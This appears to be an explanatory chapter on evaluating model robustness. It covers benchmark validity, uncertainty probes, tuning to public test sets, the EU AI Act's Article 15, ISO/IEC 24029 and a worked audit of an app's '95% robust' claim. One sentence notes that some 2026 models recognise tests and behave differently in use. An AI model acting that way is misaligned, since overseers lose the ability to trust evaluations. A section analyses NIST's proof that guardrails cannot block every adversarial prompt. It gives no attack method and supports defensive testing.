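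$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group} \mid \text{ordinary model})}$$

A high K means that the misleading clue accounts for much of the task's difficulty. The table gives K and the results on the three criteria for four benchmarks. The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. A higher agreement figure means that agreement depends more on similarity in K.

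| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG fails all three criteria, while MultiNLI fails only the third. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so it poses a different problem from Waterbirds and, unsurprisingly, a different method performs best on it. Averaging a method's scores over the two would hide this difference. Bell and colleagues instead advise calculating K for one's own data and trusting the benchmark with the closest value.

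The third criterion is the weakest of the three because it depends on how well each benchmark agrees with a few others, so a benchmark that tests something real but unusual could fail it. Calculating K also requires labels for the misleading clue, which many real datasets lack.

Rankings of models can be as unstable as rankings of methods. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which alters images by gradually increasing amounts, found that the ranking of image classifiers changed with the type of alteration.

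When every study chooses its own tests, readers can't tell whether two results conflict. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad et al., 2026) surveyed work on uncertainty probes, small models that use a language model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is reliable. No two studies used the same combination of shifted datasets, and 54% tested only one type of shift.

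To see how much this matters, Stacey and colleagues trained over 2,000 probes and tested them under the same set of shifts. These are results for short answers from Llama 3.1-8B, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Training data for the probe | HUQ-SATMD | SAPLMA, middle layer | Model's own probability for its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
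| Several other datasets, some on the same task | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset on the same task | −0.14 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One dataset on a different task | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

HUQ-SATMD could look fully robust in a study that tested only the second condition, but it would look worse than chance in one that tested only the third. The method in the last column needs no training, so shifts in training data can't affect it, and it beats both probes in almost every shifted condition. Yet 46% of the surveyed studies left out strong baselines like this.

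### How repeated tuning wears out a public test

Suppose a team builds 200 versions of a model, tests them all on the same 1,000 public images and publishes the best. If every version has a true accuracy of 70%, the best will score about 74% by luck, for the same reason that the worst of ten harmless perturbations looks harmful. On new images, it would score about 70%. Versions of one model usually share many mistakes, so chance makes their scores differ less. If half of the variance in their scores is shared, the best will score about 73%.

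A whole field can do the same thing slowly. Researchers publish the methods that score well and others build on them, so over the years the field selects for ideas that suit that particular test. Scores keep rising, but a growing share of the improvement may not carry over to anything else.

A large test set limits the effect of luck. With 50,000 images, the best of the 200 equal versions would gain only about 0.6 points by chance. Years of work on ImageNet don't seem to have made its ranking of models unreliable, since models that were more accurate on it were almost always more accurate on ImageNetV2 too. But a large test set doesn't help when a training method resembles the test, as Patch Gaussian's noise patches resembled the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

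Tests can also stop being useful without any tuning, if their builders keep only items that current models get wrong. Taori and colleagues give the example of SWAG, a test of everyday reasoning that its builders had filtered in this way. The best model scored 59% at publication and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new model called BERT scored 86%. The filtering had produced questions that were hard only for the older models.

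The usual protection is a private test set that the developer uses once, after all choices are final. If the result leads to further changes, the next version needs a new set. Developers who report a score on a public test should say how many versions they tried, because readers can't judge the best score without knowing how many it was chosen from.

Some 2026 models can also recognise a test, so their behaviour in it may not match their behaviour in use.

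### Article 15 and ISO/IEC 24029

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their use. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup systems, and must resist attempts to manipulate them, including adversarial examples and tampering with training data. Developers must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

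Article 15 gives no number, test or perturbation budget, so a buyer can't tell from a claim of compliance how often a system fails in bad light.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set start dates of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Anyone who relies on Article 15 should check the amended text for the date that covers their system.

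ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of international documents on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) is an overview that divides the methods into statistical, formal and empirical. Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, which prove that a network's output stays within stated limits for a range of inputs. A further part, on statistical methods, has been in development. The published parts describe how to assess a network but don't set a required level of robustness, so a company that cites them still has to report its results.

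### NIST's proof about fixed safeguards

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. *IEEE Security & Privacy* had published the article in May. In the preprint, Vassilev (2025), *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. The main argument has four steps:

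1. Take a prompt x that the policy blocks, a number n, and the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n".
2. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each prints at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
3. Suppose a checker could prove the statement for some x. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and all proofs until it found that x, and print it.
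4. The length of this program grows only with the logarithm of n, so for a large n the program is shorter than n. But it prints x, which contradicts the statement. The checker can therefore never prove it.

This shows a real limit on what a checker can prove. But the unprovable statement is about how long a program must be to print the prompt x, not about whether x is harmful, and the policy already blocks x. The proof therefore doesn't show that any harmful prompt gets through. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt has the same limit on what it can prove, yet no harmful prompt gets past it.

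Even if NIST's conclusion is correct, it means only that a successful prompt exists. Vassilev stresses that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find one. The proof also gives no failure rate, so it can't be used to tell a system that anyone can break in a minute from one that takes experts a year.

The practical advice has better support from experience. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, broke 13 published defences. NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails against them, and preparing to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. Vassilev aims to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. Testers can estimate that cost, but no test can establish that a chatbot resists every possible prompt. A claim about a chatbot's safeguards should therefore give the test date and how much effort the attackers made.

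### An audit of "our model is 95% robust"

Suppose an electricity company has an app that reads meters from customers' photographs, and its brochure claims, "Our model is 95% robust." An auditor could ask these questions, in this order:

| Question | The company's first answer | An answer that would make the claim meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of what? | 76% accuracy on altered photographs, divided by 80% on the originals | Separate shares for right readings, wrong readings and requests for a new photograph |
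| Under what changes? | Blur, glare and tilt, added by software | The conditions in which customers take photographs |
| Average or worst case? | The average of the three; with glare, accuracy was 71% | An average over customers, and a separate test for people who try to cheat |
| Compared with what? | The same photographs before alteration | Technicians' photographs of the same meters |
| Did anyone tune the model on this test? | Yes, 60 versions | New photographs that the company uses once |
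| How many independent items? | 1,000 photographs, each altered in three ways | One photograph from each of 600 randomly chosen customers |
| What result is good enough? | Nobody had decided | At most 10% wrong readings, a limit set before the test |

The first answer changes the meaning most. A customer would probably take "95% robust" to mean one mistake in 20, but the app failed on 24 of every 100 altered photographs. The company had also counted every request for a new photograph as an error, though such a request is a small nuisance compared with a wrong reading, which leads to a wrong bill.

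The company then runs the test in the last column, and a technician records the true reading at each home. The app reads 432 of the 600 meters correctly from the customers' photographs, asks for a new photograph 120 times and gives 48 wrong readings. It gives 18 wrong readings from the technicians' photographs of the same meters.

The rate of wrong readings is 8%, with a 95% interval from 6.1% to 10.4%. The company therefore can't yet claim to have met its 10% limit. If it tested 1,200 customers and found the same rate, the interval would run from 6.6% to 9.7%, and it could. Until then, the brochure could read:

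> In October 2026 we tested version 4.2 of our app once, on photographs from 600 randomly chosen customers. It read 72% of meters correctly, asked for a new photograph in 20% of cases and gave a wrong reading in 8% (95% interval: 6.1% to 10.4%). When our technicians photographed the same meters, it gave a wrong reading in 3% of cases. We have not tested it against people who alter photographs to lower their bills.
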